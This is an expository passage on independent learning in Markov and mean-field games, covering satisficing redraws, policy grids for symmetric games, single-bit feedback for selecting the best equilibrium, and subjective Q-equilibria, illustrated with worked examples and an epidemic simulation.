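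At the equilibrium, play is in state 2 in roughly one round in seven. In a phase of 30,000 rounds, each player tries each of its two other actions in that state about 140 times. If chance never picked the state, play would leave state 1 only when both players experimented in the same round. They would then spend only about 150 rounds of the phase in state 2, and each player would try each alternative there about five times. The reachability assumption would still hold, but the players would have much less evidence about their actions in state 2.

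Yongacoglu and colleagues ran the game for 300 phases, or nine million rounds, from each of the 81 starting pairs. More of the runs were at the equilibrium in later phases, as the theorem predicts. The search is slow even in a game this small. If both players were unsatisfied at every pair except the equilibrium, they would need about 120 phases on average, or 3.6 million rounds, to find it by redrawing.

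The number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. With ten states and three actions, each player has 59,049 deterministic policies, and two players have about 3.5 billion pairs. The theorem still applies, but uniform redraws would be impractically slow unless a large share of the pairs were equilibria.

### Symmetric games and a grid of randomised policies

Deterministic policies cannot form an equilibrium in a game whose only equilibria are mixed. Drawing from all randomised policies doesn't work either, because the chance of hitting any particular one is zero. For symmetric Markov games, Yongacoglu and colleagues have players draw from a finite grid of randomised policies. Their method keeps the exploration phases and the rule that satisfied players stay. The players look for an ε-equilibrium, and a player is satisfied if its policy is within ε of a best response from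 every state.

Rock-paper-scissors is a symmetric game with a single state and no pure equilibrium. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and the grid contains all mixtures whose probabilities are multiples of 0.1. None of these 66 mixtures is the exact equilibrium of one third each. But if both players show rock 30%, paper 30% and scissors 40% of the time, the most either could gain is 0.1, by switching to rock, so the grid is fine enough for a tolerance of 0.1. Using multiples of 0.01 lowers the tolerance to 0.01 but requires 5,151 mixtures.

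A Markov game is symmetric if the players have the same actions and discount factor, and swapping two players' actions swaps their payoffs and leaves the probabilities of the next state unchanged. In a symmetric game, the copying argument from the section on randomised strategies also works for policies. The paths it constructs stay inside the grid if all the players share the same grid and that grid contains an ε-equilibrium.

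An unsatisfied player who draws a policy from the grid has some chance of drawing the one another player is using. Players copy each other only by chance in this way, since they can't see each other's policies, but this is enough for the proof that, with suitable settings, they reach an ε-equilibrium with high probability. Yongacoglu and colleagues describe the algorithm as the first with such a guarantee for symmetric games with any number of players.

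The guarantee gives little information about how long learning takes. With 66 policies and a redraw probability of one half, two unsatisfied players draw a particular pair of policies about once in 17,000 phases, and five players draw a particular profile about once in 40 billion. Players find an equilibrium sooner if many grid profiles qualify, so a generous tolerance shortens the search a great deal.

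General two-player Markov games also have paths to ε-equilibrium, but the proof constructs these paths by changing a policy gradually, which may require mixtures that are not on the grid.

### One bit of feedback

All these algorithms rely on satisficing paths, and some games don't have them in deterministic policies. The three-player game with payoffs of 9 traps its players because two of them are content and can't tell that the third is not. Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin (2026), in *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback*, get round this by letting each player broadcast a single bit after each phase:

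1. Every player draws a deterministic policy uniformly at random and uses it for a phase, with occasional experiments.
2. From its own payoffs, each player estimates what its policy earned and what a best response would have earned.
3. If the shortfall exceeds the player's tolerance, it signals that it is discontent. Otherwise it signals that it is content with a probability that rises with its payoff, and discontent the rest of the time.
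4. If everybody signals content, each player gives one point to the policy it has just used.

After a set number of phases, each player commits to the policy with the most points. During the search, players redraw after every phase whether or not they are content, so this isn't win-stay, lose-shift, and they don't need a path to the equilibrium. In the three-player game, a random draw gives the equilibrium once in 27 phases on average, and at every other profile at least one player is discontent. If the players judge their shortfalls correctly, only the equilibrium actions can earn a point.

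The probability in step 3 makes the players favour equilibria with a high total payoff. In the simplest version, a content player with payoff u signals content with probability ξ^(c − u), where c is an upper limit on payoffs and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that all players share. When players signal independently, their exponents add up, so the chance that they all signal content depends on the sum of their payoffs. In Pradelski and Young's coordination game, with payoffs divided by 50, each player gets 1 at (B, B) and 0.8 at (A, A). With c = 1 and ξ = 0.01, both players always signal content at (B, B) but only about 16% of the time at (A, A), so (B, B) gets about six times as many points. Under Pradelski and Young's own rule, with an experimentation rate of 1%, discontent players were almost as likely to settle at (A, A) as at (B, B).

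A designer can also give some players more weight, or replace the sum of payoffs with their product. The tolerances also affect which outcomes pass the test. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player at (C, C) could gain 2 by defecting. If both tolerances are above 2, (C, C) passes and has the highest total payoff. If they are below 1, only (D, D) passes.

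When the tolerance is between 1 and 2, (D, D) passes, and so do the two cells where one player exploits the other, which tie for the highest total, 5. Each player gives points only to its own action, so D gets points from two of these three cells and C from one. After enough phases both players commit to D, for a total of only 2. Kiremitci and colleagues rule this out by assuming that a single equilibrium has the highest total. They also require ξ to be small enough that this equilibrium earns more points than all the others together.

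Their theorem bounds the regret, meaning the difference between what the best equilibrium would have earned over the whole period and what the players earned. The expected regret is at most a constant, plus a term that grows with the logarithm of time, plus a term proportional to time and to the experimentation rate. The last term arises because the players choose the equilibrium that is best while everybody experiments, which may not be best after they stop. In a second version, the players never completely stop exploring. They use another bit at the start of each phase to announce whether they want to explore, and everybody explores if anyone wants to.

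The method does not need a path, but it has to search exhaustively instead. The number of exploration phases in the theorem grows at least with the square of the number of joint policies, and the number of joint policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Players must also signal honestly, because a player that reported contentment only at the equilibria it prefers could steer the choice. Kiremitci and colleagues show that a player can also increase its own weight in the total just by using a smaller ξ than the others.

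### Satisfied by mistake

So far the players have been able to see the state. If they can't, longer phases don't necessarily correct their mistakes, because a Q-learner may be estimating the wrong quantity.

Suppose a Q-learning player faces a tit-for-tat opponent in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a discount factor of 0.9. The player has no memory of earlier rounds, so its Q-table has a single state with one entry for each action. If it keeps defecting, the opponent defects too. Defecting then yields 1 and the occasional experiment with cooperation yields 0, so the player concludes that it is best responding. If it keeps cooperating, the opponent cooperates too, and the table shows 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting before any future payoffs, so the player concludes that it should change. But always cooperating is worth 30, while always defecting is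 worth 14, including the 5 from the first round, when tit-for-tat still cooperates. The player is satisfied with the worse policy and unsatisfied with the better one, however long it measures, because its table can't record that cooperating now makes the opponent cooperate in the next round.

In *Independent Learning in Mean-Field Games*, Yongacoglu and colleagues study this problem in games with many similar players. Each player has its own state, such as its location in a road network. Other players affect it only through the mean field, which is the share of players in each state. A player might see everybody's state, its own state and the mean field, its own state and a rough signal such as "congested", or only its own state.

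Each player treats what it observes as the whole state. During a phase, it learns one table of what its current policy earns after each observation and another of Q-values. The player keeps its policy if, for every observation, the policy's earnings are within a tolerance of the highest Q-value. Otherwise it may draw a new policy from a grid. Every policy in the grid gives each action positive probability, so the players don't need separate experiments.

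Both tables converge if all players hold their policies fixed and the states keep mixing, even when the observations leave out something important. They converge to the correct values for an imaginary problem in which whatever the player can't see is redrawn at random each round, according to how often it occurs with the current observation in the long run. The player's own policy affects those frequencies, so changing the policy can change the imaginary problem.

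Yongacoglu and colleagues call a profile a subjective Q-equilibrium if every player passes its own test. The tables are correct, and the subjective test matches the true one, in two cases:

- every player sees everybody's state
- every player sees its own state and the mean field, and all the other players use the same policy.

The second condition can easily fail. In one of their examples, three players move among states 0, 1 and 2. Player 1 stays in whichever of states 1 and 2 it reaches first, and player 2 always heads for state 2. Player 3 is in state 0 and sees that there is one player in each state. If player 2 is the one in state 1, it is about to move to state 2, and otherwise nobody else will move. When player 3 makes the same observation twice in a row, it can rule out the first possibility, because player 2 would have moved by now. The current observation is therefore not enough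 to predict the next one. If players 1 and 2 had the same policy, it wouldn't matter which of them was in which state.

Learners who draw their policies separately will usually have different ones, so this is the normal situation during learning. Yongacoglu and colleagues prove that when players see the mean field, a subjective equilibrium exists for any positive tolerance, and the algorithm reaches one with high probability if the phases are long enough. This may not be a true equilibrium. The copying argument also works for beliefs, because players with the same policy end up with the same tables. It is not known whether a subjective equilibrium always exists when players see only a rough signal or only their own state.

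Yongacoglu and colleagues argue that the concept is useful because it predicts where such learners will stop. Each player can check from its own data whether the condition holds, which isn't possible for a true equilibrium. Stopping somewhere else may also be acceptable in practice. They cite a 2019 ride-hailing study in which each driver's Q-values depended only on what that driver could see. These were not true Q-values, but the method outperformed earlier centralised ones.

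Their own evidence is a simulation of 20 players in an epidemic. Each player is in good, medium or bad condition, sees whether at least 35% of the players are in bad condition, and chooses to go out, wait or seek treatment. Going out adds 5 to a player's payoff, being in bad condition subtracts 10, and treatment subtracts 3. Going out is riskier when more players are in bad condition. A player in medium condition who goes out ends up in bad condition about 22% of the time if two of the 20 players are already in bad condition, and about 70% of the time if seven are.

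In 250 trials, each with 20 phases of 25,000 rounds, the share at a subjective equilibrium rose as follows:

| Phases completed | Share of trials at a subjective equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 57.6% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 15 | 81.6% |
| 19 | 84.4% |

On average, 19.75 of the 20 players were satisfied in the later phases, so the trials that hadn't reached a subjective equilibrium usually had only one or two unsatisfied players.

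The test was lenient, since a player could estimate that it was 6.5 short of the best total, more than the value of a whole outing, and still keep its policy. The grid contained around 10²² policies, so random draws could succeed within 20 phases only because a large share of policies passed the test. Yongacoglu and colleagues counted a trial as a success when all the players judged themselves satisfied. They did not measure how much each player could actually have gained by changing its policy, so the simulation doesn't show how far these profiles were from equilibrium.

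They counted how many players used a "sensible" policy and found far fewer of them than satisfied players. They take this as a sign that play often settled with different players doing different things. The count is hard to interpret because their text and their formula for the sensible policy disagree. The text recommends treatment for players in bad condition and waiting for those in medium condition when many others are sick, but the formula reverses the two. Waiting leaves a player's condition unchanged, so a player who followed the formula would rarely recover.
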